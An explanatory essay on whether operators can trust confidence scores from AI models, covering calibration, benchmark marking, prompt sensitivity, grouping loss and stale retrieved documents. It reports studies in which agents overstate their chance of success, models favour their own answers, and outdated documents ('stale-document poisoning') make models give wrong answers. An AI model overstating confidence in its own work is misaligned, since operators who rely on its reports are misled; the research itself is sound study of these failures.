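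Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined are marked this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With *t* at 75%, the model loses three points for each error, so the 20% guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points. A guess with a 75% chance of being right averages zero.

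This explains why models guess, but not why they attach high scores to their guesses, since a model could guess and report 20%. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point whether the model reports 20% or 99%, so the marking does nothing to correct false confidence. The pretraining penalty does correct it, and a reward for honest scores would too. Kalai and colleagues base their case on this logic and on the survey of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train the same model under both marking schemes and compare the results.

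### When a model rates its own work

A model also tends to give an answer a higher score when the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same proposed answers in either the user's or the assistant's part of the conversation, then asked six models how confident they were in them. All six were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's part. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "very low" and "somewhat high". The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases.

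Presenting the model's answer as the user's also reduced the ECE, by 10 to 26 points depending on the method, and the researchers recommend it as a simple remedy. But the models rated all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, and any change that lowers every score will reduce the ECE in such a test. The result shows that the label affects the scores, but not that models are better at telling right from wrong when they rate a user's answer.

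Kim and Kang found a smaller effect without any such label. They gave models a question with an answer already filled in, without saying who had written it, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. On questions that a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one. The difference must have come from the content of the answers. A model that rates an answer as likely enough to write can be expected to rate it as likely to be true, so asking a model to check its own recommendation does not provide an independent opinion.

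Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested agents on online shopping, simulated household chores and copies of real websites. The stated confidence of agents based on GPT-5.1 exceeded their success rate on all five test sets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev suggests that this happens because an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it, but the study did not test this explanation.

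Results from programming agents only partly fit this explanation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | One quarter through | Three quarters through | After the work | Actual success rate |
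|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The results count against commitment as the main cause, since confidence should then start low and rise as the agent invests more in its approach. Gemini's average estimate was 99% before any work began, and all three models' estimates fell during the work. They fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop was no use as a warning. But a separate copy made the estimates, so the experiment tests the effect of commitment only indirectly.

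*Last Step Matters* (2026) compared the confidence agents stated at the final step of long tasks with their average over the first 70% of the steps. Final confidence was 15 points above that average in runs that succeeded and 6 points below it in runs that failed, and confidence in the two groups diverged in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If the agents had merely been defending their choices, their confidence would have risen in both groups.

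Kaddour and colleagues favour another explanation, that finished work looks plausible and the reviewer relies on that impression. Before trying to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a setting in the browser engine would be hard to find. The reviewing copy saw a tidy piece of code and gave 82%, but the code failed. Similarly, a well-written account of the packet loss in Leeds could raise an assistant's score without adding any evidence about the optical module. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, as we would expect if this explanation is right, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

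### Errors that repeat

Agreement scores do not depend on a model's rating of its own work, but they fail when runs repeat the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. An agreement score would rightly have been low. They also asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but in ten attempts the model always answered two or three. At least five attempts must therefore have given the same wrong answer, which would have had an agreement score of 50% or more.

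The two errors have different causes. The model had no reliable information about the birthday, so its answers varied between dates. In the counting question, the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters, a weakness that affects every run. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word before answering, counts the letters reliably.

Agreement between runs can be misleading when the runs share errors. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly. If the errors in different runs were independent, five runs would all be wrong about once in 100,000 questions. But if half of the errors come from a flaw that produces the same wrong answer every time, 5% of all questions will get five identical wrong answers and an agreement score of 100%. Fifty runs would give those questions the same score with ten times the computation.

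Using several different models does not guarantee independence either. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the letters. In 87% of cases in the programming study, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Gemini predicted success for almost every task, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been predictions of success. When three models agree, an operator may therefore be seeing the same overconfidence in each of them. These cases show that shared errors happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

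### Why scores are too high on hard questions

The hard-easy effect can arise without any bias towards confidence. Score A from the first section was 90% for all 1,000 recommendations and was perfectly calibrated. Accuracy was 70% on the 200 harder cases and 95% on the 800 easier ones, so Score A was 20 points too high on the harder cases and 5 points too low on the easier ones. A score that only partly reflects difficulty has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it stays too close to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

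Michael and colleagues give this explanation, and their test on life expectancy fits it. Widening the margin from one year to 20 years raised the average true probability by 82 points, to 92%, but raised average stated confidence by only 46 points, to 80.5%.

Regression to the mean makes scores too high on some questions and too low on others, but it does not raise the average. It can explain nearly all of the error of the reasoning models in this test, whose average confidence was almost exactly right. The ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence when the true probability was 52.8%, so the extra 14 points must have another cause, such as post-training. Michael and colleagues also point to "unknown unknowns", where a model lacks a relevant fact and has no sign that it is missing.

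### The same answer with a different score

A score can change even when the answer and the evidence stay the same. Kim and Kang tested this on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, mostly on general knowledge and school subjects, which gave 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. The model first wrote a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated confidence and the mark for correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when they measured its token confidence.

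In one version, the model received only the question, followed by "Answer:". In another, it received the original prompt, which asked for the shortest possible guess and a probability, followed by "Guess:". The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
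| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

With the bare question, token confidence ranked the answers barely better than chance and clearly worse than stated confidence did. With the original prompt, it ranked them better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed how the scores ranked the answers as well as the scale of the scores.

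The average ECE of token confidence was about the same after both prompts, but the direction of the error changed. Token confidence was lower than accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and higher in all 20 after the original prompt. Within single combinations, the two errors often differed in size. Changing the prompt reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. It also reversed which had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20. These counts include only reversals too clear to put down to chance.

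This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence. If it is likely to begin "The capital of France is", then "Paris" gets a low probability as the first word, however strongly the model favours Paris as the answer. When told to be brief, the model is likely to begin with the answer itself. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. They turned the bare question into the original prompt in stages, and AUROC improved most when they added the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the request for a probability left AUROC almost unchanged but raised average token confidence from 0.66 to 0.73.

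The bare question is a harsh test, because the model wrote its guess under a different prompt. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short answer, the shift was much smaller and produced no clear reversals. It was also small for four of the five models when they chose from lettered options. An organisation can avoid the worst of the problem by measuring token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer. The problem returns if one program writes a recommendation and another scores it. Using a larger model does not solve it, since the shift was at least as large in four models of up to 72 billion parameters.

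The shift also affects attempts to correct a score. Kim and Kang fitted a conversion from raw token confidence to realistic percentages under one prompt and applied it to the same answers under the other. In all 20 combinations, it did worse than a conversion fitted under that other prompt.

Stated confidence had a different weakness, which was that in these small models it could depend more on the form of a name than on whether the answer was right. One of the datasets lists several accepted forms of each answer. Replacing the first listed form with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points, although both were correct. Across all four datasets, replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 6 points, and in 22% of those pairs the wrong answer got the higher score.

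### Wording, scales and rounding

The wording of the request can also change the score. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and compared five methods of obtaining a score. For stated confidence, they used seven prompts. Some asked for a number from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100%. Some asked for "certainty" or "probability" instead of "confidence". Others offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. In one case, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on the prompt.

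That is an extreme case. The average over the seven prompts was 70%, so most of them must have produced fairly high scores. Overall, stated confidence varied more with the prompt than the other four methods did. The comparison is not quite even, because the prompts for stated confidence differed in scale and vocabulary, while those for the other methods were mostly light rewordings of the instruction to answer. Stated confidence was also steadier in large models such as GPT-4o than in small ones.

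Some changes of wording make a model re-examine the evidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers either to judge whether a piece of code was correct or to search for bugs first. In one task, on a book identifier in an online library catalogue, the estimate was 85% with the first wording and 25% with the second. The reviewer searching for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and the code did fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, the search for bugs lowered estimates by 16 points on failed tasks and by 8 on successful ones, which suggests that it found some real problems, although the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, estimates fell by 11 or 12 points on both, so the new wording lowered the scores without helping to separate good code from bad. An operator who saw only a drop in the score would not know whether the model had found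 a real problem or the wording had lowered scores in general.

Models often round the confidence they state, so their scores distinguish fewer levels of confidence. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the scores from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report a more extreme case, in which Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 96% would move more than half of all outputs from accepted to checked, and no threshold in between would move only some of them.

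The gaps between the few available values also make methods hard to compare. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of outputs that a threshold rejects, which gives only a few points. Agreement between repeated answers ranked best when they joined the points with straight lines, but worst when they used steps, as they recommend.

Replacing percentages with words does not remove the inconsistency. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), 13 models answered questions from 11 datasets and used phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" when they were unsure. The researchers compared each sentence with further answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict it. For each model and dataset, they then averaged this agreement score over all sentences containing a given phrase, such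 as "I think", to give the phrase a numerical meaning.

These meanings held up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, where they differed from individual sentences' agreement scores by 12 points on average. On other datasets the average difference was 20 points. For GPT-5 it rose from 11 points to 26, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 8 to 12. The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from sentences with no such phrase, which usually ranked as the most confident. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An operator who has learned what "it is likely" means in an assistant's answers about routers cannot assume it means the same in its answers about contracts. And since the study compared words with agreement rather than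 with the truth, a phrase with a stable meaning could still appear in wrong answers.

### What this means for a display

Suppose the supplier of the Leeds engineer's assistant edits the assistant's prompt overnight. A fault that scored 92% yesterday now scores 80%, although the logs, the module and the proposed repair are the same. With a threshold of 90%, the engineer would have replaced the module without a check yesterday, but today will spend ten minutes checking first. The engineer may reasonably, but wrongly, think that the network has changed.

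A new model version can have the same effect, even if its answers are no better or worse. In the life-expectancy test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, made almost equally good guesses, with average true probabilities of 54.5% and 54.0%. Average confidence fell from 53% to 50%. A supplier who compared only these averages would have missed that the newer model's scores responded less to question difficulty. The slope that measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty rose from 0.18 to 0.33.

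Changes in the output format are easy to overlook because they may look like design choices. A scale from 0 to 10 turns 92% into 9, and a set of phrases turns it into something like "very likely", which the software may later convert back into a different percentage. A display should therefore record the prompt, model version and format behind each score, and mark the date of any change. After a change, the operator should not compare the new scores with the old ones or apply the old threshold to them until someone has checked the new scores against results.

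## If a score is right on average, can an operator rely on it in a single case?

A score can be calibrated and still be far too high for some cases, as Score A was for the harder ones. Suppose an assistant gives all of its 1,000 recommendations a score of 90%, and 900 are correct. Of the 1,000 cases, 900 are similar to those the assistant was built for, and its recommendations are correct in 93% of them (837 cases). The other 100 are unfamiliar, perhaps because the equipment is new or the logs are out of date, and its recommendations are correct in only 63% of them (63 cases), but an operator with one of these cases still sees a score of 90%.

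### Unlike cases with the same score

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this pattern in real scores in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked a small open model, Mistral-7B, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with repeated answers. The scores were close to the share of correct answers overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Language can have a similar effect. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the confidence of Llama 3 models is calibrated only in English.

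Even within one subject, scores that are right on average can be too high for some answers and too low for others. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, scored another small model's answers to exam questions and corrected the scores topic by topic. Among the computer-security answers with scores of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But the model was right on only 50.0% of these answers when it had considered several plausible options in its written reasoning, and on 90.6% when it had not, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers chose this topic as an illustration, so the typical gap may be smaller.

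### When the difference changes the decision

How much such a difference matters depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. In *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Oxford uses the same rule as the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues: a correct action gains 1, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and doing nothing gains 0. If the probability of being correct is *p*, the average gain from acting is

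*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is zero when *p* equals *t* and positive when *p* is higher, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct is at least *t*. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct action does good, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 9 and the threshold is 90%. The same rule gives the Leeds engineer's threshold of 80%. Compared with checking, wrong advice wastes 40 minutes and correct advice saves ten, so the ratio is 4.

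With errors nine times as costly, acting on all 1,000 recommendations gives these results:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 837 | 63 | 900 |
| Average gain per case | 0.30 | −2.70 | 0 |
| Total gain | 270 | −270 | 0 |

The operator gains nothing overall, as expected from a score exactly at the threshold. An operator who could tell the two kinds of case apart would act only on the familiar ones and gain 270.

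If an error does as much harm as a correct action does good, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Both kinds of case are above that threshold, so telling them apart would not change any decision. It would matter only if the threshold were between 63% and 93%.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the harm an imperfect score does to decisions into two parts. The first comes from miscalibration, and an organisation can remove it by converting each score to the accuracy observed at that score. The second comes from cases with different true probabilities sharing a score, and it remains after the conversion. It depends partly on the "grouping loss", the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. In the example, the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.27² = 0.0081.

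Giving the two kinds of case separate scores would lower the Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.082, but a given grouping loss can do the most harm when the calibrated score is at the threshold. For the costs in the table, the formulas of Perez-Lebel and colleagues put the lost gain between 0.08 and 0.45 per case, and the actual figure is 0.27. They also tested six models on detecting hate speech in 14 sets of texts. Brier score, AUROC and calibration error explained at most 10% of the variation in how much additional training improved decisions beyond recalibration, while an estimate based on the grouping loss and the threshold explained about half.

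### Rare errors at very high confidence

Operators who use the same system may have different thresholds. Wu and colleagues therefore average the gain over all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1, assuming that the operator acts whenever the score *s* is at least *t*. A correct answer gains 1 at every threshold up to *s*, so its average gain is *s*. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) at each of those thresholds, so its average gain is *s* + ln(1 − *s*), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. Over many cases, the average gain is highest when *s* equals the true probability that the answer is correct, so exaggerated confidence lowers it.

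ECE can hide such errors. Wu and colleagues compare two models that each get two answers right and two wrong. Model A assigns 70% confidence to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones. Model B assigns 90% to its right answers, 1% to one wrong answer and 99% to the other. The average gap between confidence and result is 0.30 for both, but A earns 0.32 per answer and B earns −0.45, almost entirely because of the one error at 99%. The 0.30 gap is calculated without the usual binning. If B's scores of 90% and 99% fall into the same bin, its ECE drops to 0.20 and it looks better than A.

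The same thing happened with two real models on short factual questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were each right about 20% of the time and had almost the same ECE, 0.68 and 0.69. But Llama averaged −2.97 per answer and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence scores close to 100%. A model that never answered would get zero, so averaged over all thresholds, a user would have done better to ignore both models than to rely on either one's scores.

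This measure still does not solve the problem of unlike cases. The 1,000 recommendations scored 90% average 0.67, which looks respectable, but acting on them gains nothing when an error does nine times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good. Separate scores of 93% and 63% would raise the average only to 0.70. An organisation that knows this ratio for its own work should therefore also calculate the gain at its own threshold.

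### Which group does the case belong to?

An obvious remedy is to show 93% for familiar cases and 63% for unfamiliar ones. Multicalibration extends this idea by requiring a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. A common algorithm finds the combination of group and score level where the error matters most, given its size and the number of cases, and changes the score there to the observed accuracy. Since this can create errors in overlapping groups, the algorithm repeats this step until all the errors are small.

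In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models because they expected accuracy to differ widely between tasks, such as naming the capitals of American states and citing academic papers. The choice of groups affects the results. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning to groups based on topic, the Brier score fell by between 4.5% and 15% on four sets of questions.

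Statistics alone cannot settle which groups to use. The fault in Leeds involves packet loss, is on an old link and happened at night. The assistant may have been right 93% of the time on packet loss, 80% on old links and 88% at night, and all three figures would be accurate. This is known as the reference class problem. Multicalibration can make the score correct on average within each of these groups, but it doesn't guarantee the right figure for packet loss on old links at night unless that combination is also one of the groups used for calibration.

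Narrower groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer past results. If the assistant was right in 63 of 100 unfamiliar cases, its long-run accuracy in such cases is probably between 53% and 72%. If it was right in 6 of 10, the range is about 26% to 88%. Detommaso and colleagues warn that multicalibration can fit scores to chance patterns in small groups. The narrowest group contains only the case at hand, where the recommendation is either right or wrong. The probability that it is right is then arguably either 0 or 1, and past cases cannot show which.

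An operator therefore cannot expect a score to give the one true probability for a case. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has checked the score on cases that are similar in the ways most likely to affect accuracy. For a new kind of case, there may be no such results. In *Military AI*, an opinion article about automated advice in defence and government, Oktenli argues that a score of 87% means something within the range of situations in which a system was validated and almost nothing outside it, although it looks the same on the screen. Accuracy outside that range may still be well above zero, as it was for the unfamiliar cases in the example, but the operator would not know that it was 63% unless someone had measured it.

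### When the operator also has an opinion

Operators usually form their own view of a case, and they may know things the system does not. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that even a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a rational person from making the best use of both the score and their own view.

Their theorem covers decisions with two options and two possible outcomes, such as whether to replace a module and whether a new module would stop the packet loss. The engineer forms a level of confidence before seeing the score, and on average higher confidence goes with a higher chance of success. A rational engineer, in their sense, never becomes less willing to act when the score or the engineer's own confidence rises. They show that in infinitely many situations, every rule a rational engineer could follow does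 worse than the best possible rule.

The table shows a small example from their proof, with numbers added. Each of the six combinations occurs 100 times, and the percentages show how often a new module would stop the packet loss.

| Engineer's own confidence | Score 50% | Score 60% | Score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | – | – |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The score is calibrated, since the average of each column equals the score at the top. Success rates also rise with the engineer's confidence, from 30% when it is low to 60% when it is moderate and 70% when it is high. But when the score is 60%, a new module works 90% of the time if the engineer is moderately confident and only 30% of the time if the engineer is highly confident. This could happen if one kind of fault tends to fool the engineer and the assistant only partly recognises it.

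Suppose a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, so the threshold is 50%. The best rule is to act only in the three combinations with a 90% success rate, which gains 240. When the score is 60%, this rule requires the engineer to act at medium confidence but not at high confidence, which few people would think of doing. The most a rational engineer can gain is 200, by also acting in the bad combination.

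Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose making the score "human-aligned", so that the chance of success never falls when the score and the operator's confidence both rise. Multicalibration achieves this if the groups are the operator's confidence levels. The assistant would first ask how confident the engineer is. A highly confident engineer would then see 90%, 30% and 90% in the three cases where the screen now shows 50%, 60% and 90%, and could gain the full 240 by following the score.

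The theorem proves that such situations exist but doesn't show that they are common. To look for them in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used an existing set of 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city in a photograph. People did better with the AI's score than without it on all four tasks, but they beat the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was closest. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that closer alignment made the difference.

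Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They could revise the guess after seeing the AI's score, which was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But when the researchers kept the same biased selection of cards and applied multicalibration to the score, the improvement was only about 2 points. Alignment seems to matter, but multicalibration, the proposed way of producing it, had a small effect here.

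Alignment could also help operators learn from experience when to trust a score. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that with perfect alignment the best rule is to compare the score with a threshold that depends on the operator's own confidence. With four levels of confidence and 13 possible scores, the operator then has to learn four thresholds instead of the right decision for each of 52 combinations.

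They tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment made fewer serious mistakes while learning than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where a higher score often did not mean a higher chance of being right. The algorithms learned the outcome of every case, whatever they decided, but an engineer who leaves a module in place may never find out whether a new one would have helped.

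### The probability of being right and the merit of acting

Even a correct probability for the case at hand would not be enough for the operator to decide what to do. Oktenli likewise notes that a confidence score is not a judgement about whether acting is wise. The decision also depends on the possible consequences, the alternatives and whether the operator can undo the action, and these can vary between cases with the same score.

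Suppose the engineer has faults on two links, and a new module has a 92% chance of fixing each. On the first link, the engineer can put the old module back within minutes, so a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good. The threshold is 75%, so the engineer should act. The second link has no backup and serves a hospital, so a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a success does good. The threshold is about 95%, so the engineer should check first.

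Doing nothing can also cause harm, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a more general formula for the threshold that accounts for this. If a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the threshold is 90% when inaction loses nothing. If failing to act on a correct recommendation also loses 9, the threshold falls to 9/19, or about 47%. A doctor may therefore be right to treat a patient for a dangerous infection that the patient probably doesn't have.

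It is sometimes better to try a quick fix first, even when another action is more likely to work. Suppose replacing the module takes 50 minutes and works 92% of the time, while restarting it takes two minutes and works 30% of the time. An engineer who tries a restart first and replaces the module only if that fails will spend 2 + 0.7 × 50 = 37 minutes on average instead of 50. An assistant that showed only its most confident recommendation would leave out the restart.

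### Is an imperfect score better than none?

*Beyond calibration* (2022) found large differences between groups in image and text classifiers that were calibrated overall, and concluded that these differences cast doubt on using such models for individual decisions. But an operator still has to decide, and the alternative to an imperfect score is often a rough guess. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that if the operator has only the score, the best rule is to convert it to observed accuracy and compare the result with the threshold. Because ignoring the score is also an option, this rule does at least as well on average as ignoring it.

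The examples support this. If an error loses four times as much as a correct action gains, an operator gains 500 by acting on all 1,000 recommendations and nothing by rejecting them all. Acting only on the familiar cases would gain 585, so the plain score provides most of the benefit. Even in the table built to show how calibrated scores fail, the engineer could gain 200 with the score but would gain only 160 without it.

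This defence of imperfect scores holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose 300 of the next 1,000 cases are unfamiliar instead of 100. The assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of case, but its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, while the screen still shows 90%. If a correct recommendation gains 1 and an error loses 4, an operator who acts on every recommendation now gains 200 overall instead of 500. If an error loses 9, the operator loses 600 overall.

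## What does a score say about old or false data?

A confidence score depends on the information the model had: the prompt, any documents a search program found for it, and what it learned in training. If that information is out of date, a model can reason well, give a high score and still be wrong. Suppose the Leeds engineer's assistant finds in the equipment inventory that the link runs through port 12. The logs show errors on port 12, so the assistant recommends a new module there, with 92% confidence. But a technician moved the link to port 14 last month without updating the inventory, so a new module in port 12 will not help the link.

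Another scoring method would not help detect old or false data. The model may give "port 12" a high token confidence because the inventory contains those words. The agreement score will be high too, because every run uses the same inventory.

Ordinary calibration tests can also miss the problem. A test that marks answers against the same files the model read would count "port 12" as correct. It could show that answers given 92% confidence match the files 92% of the time, but it would not measure how often the files are accurate.

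### How age lowers the chance of being right

Let *q* be the probability that a record still holds, *c* the probability that the recommendation is correct if it does, and *r* the probability that the recommendation is correct if it does not. Then

P(correct now) = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

When a model assumes the record is true, its score is at best an estimate of *c*. The simplest way to estimate *q* is to assume that facts of a certain kind have the same chance of changing every year. If that chance is 3%, a seven-year-old record still holds with a probability of 0.97⁷, or about 0.81. If *c* is 0.95 and *r* is zero, the recommendation is then correct with a probability of about 0.77. With a 6% yearly chance of change, that probability falls to about 0.62, but the score on the screen is 95% in both cases.

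| Age of the record | 3% change a year | 6% change a year | 20% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 3 years | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 7 years | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The table assumes that *r* is 0, so an outdated record always leads to a wrong recommendation, as it does when the engineer replaces a module in the wrong port. *r* is often higher. For example, a doctor who relies on a patient's old weight may still choose the right drug. If *r* is 0.5, the seven-year figures for 3% and 6% rise to 0.86 and 0.79.

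An organisation can estimate the yearly rate by checking a sample of its old records. If 40 out of 200 seven-year-old records are wrong, the rate is about 3% a year. The rate will vary by type of record, since an inventory of bridges goes out of date far more slowly than an on-call list. If a recommendation depends on five records that change independently, and each has a 95% chance of still being correct, there is only a 77% chance that all five are.

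Instead of using the formula, the organisation could compare the scores with what operators find in the field. It should group the records by age, among other things, because a single figure for all cases would be too low for fresh records and too high for old ones. The comparison would also show whether the model already lowers its confidence when a record is old. If it does, applying the formula as well would make the score too low.

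Even a properly reduced score doesn't show which record is in doubt, and the engineer could use that information. Suppose the inventory entry is three years old and such entries change at 6% a year. The chance that a new module in port 12 will work then falls from 92% to 76%, which is below the engineer's threshold of 80%. Acting without a check would waste almost 12 minutes on average, and the full check takes ten. The engineer can also log in to the router and see in one minute which port carries the link. If the entry is right, as it will be 83% of the time, the chance of success is back at 92% and the engineer can act. If it is wrong, the engineer does the full check. Including both checking and wasted work, this approach takes about six minutes on average, less than either alternative, but the engineer would think of it only after learning that the advice depends on a three-year-old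 entry.

### Which date is it?

A record can have several dates, and software often displays the one that is easiest to retrieve. The inventory entry might have this history:

| Event | Example | What the date means for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed the fact | March 2019: a technician plugged the cable into port 12 | The fact was true on this date |
| Someone last confirmed it | December 2023: an auditor saw the cable there | The fact was still true, and the three years in the example run from here |
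| Someone saved the file | November 2026: staff moved the inventory to new software | Nothing about the cable |
| A program built the search index | 1 December 2026 | The assistant cannot find anything added later |
| The model's training data end | Early 2026 | The model may not know about later products, faults or advice |

The formula uses the date when someone last confirmed the entry by checking the cable. Moving the file may give every entry in the inventory the same recent date, but it doesn't confirm any of them. The date of the index also matters, because the index can be out of date even when the inventory is correct. If the technician corrects the entry on 2 December, the assistant will keep using the old version until the program rebuilds the index.

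The date the training data ends matters most when the assistant answers from memory. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose right answers had changed. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. All twelve models did very well on medical advice that had changed years before their training. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for a small Qwen model. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways, so the drop may not be entirely due to how recent the changes were.

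Developers don't always publish the date on which the training data end. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, even when they do, a model's knowledge sometimes stops before that date. An operator should therefore treat a published date as the latest possible date for what the model knows, without assuming that the model knows everything up to then.

### When a document is outdated

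Many assistants look things up before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program selects passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The facts in these passages can be newer or older than the training data.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the harm from old documents by first asking models each question without a document. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly, added one outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong. The documents contained advice from official sources that had once been valid. Without an instruction to trust the document, 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's became wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Each figure comes from just over 50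 questions, but in both models the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

An organisation might well give such an instruction so that the assistant follows the organisation's procedures rather than what the model learned in training. With this instruction, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. They lost the fewest on software (17% to 35%) and the most on medicine. Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 could give the current answer to nearly all the questions, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document. The wording of the prompt strongly affects these percentages, so none of them is a general rate for assistants in ordinary use.

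The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Looking things up is therefore valuable when the documents are current, but the models relied heavily on outdated ones too.

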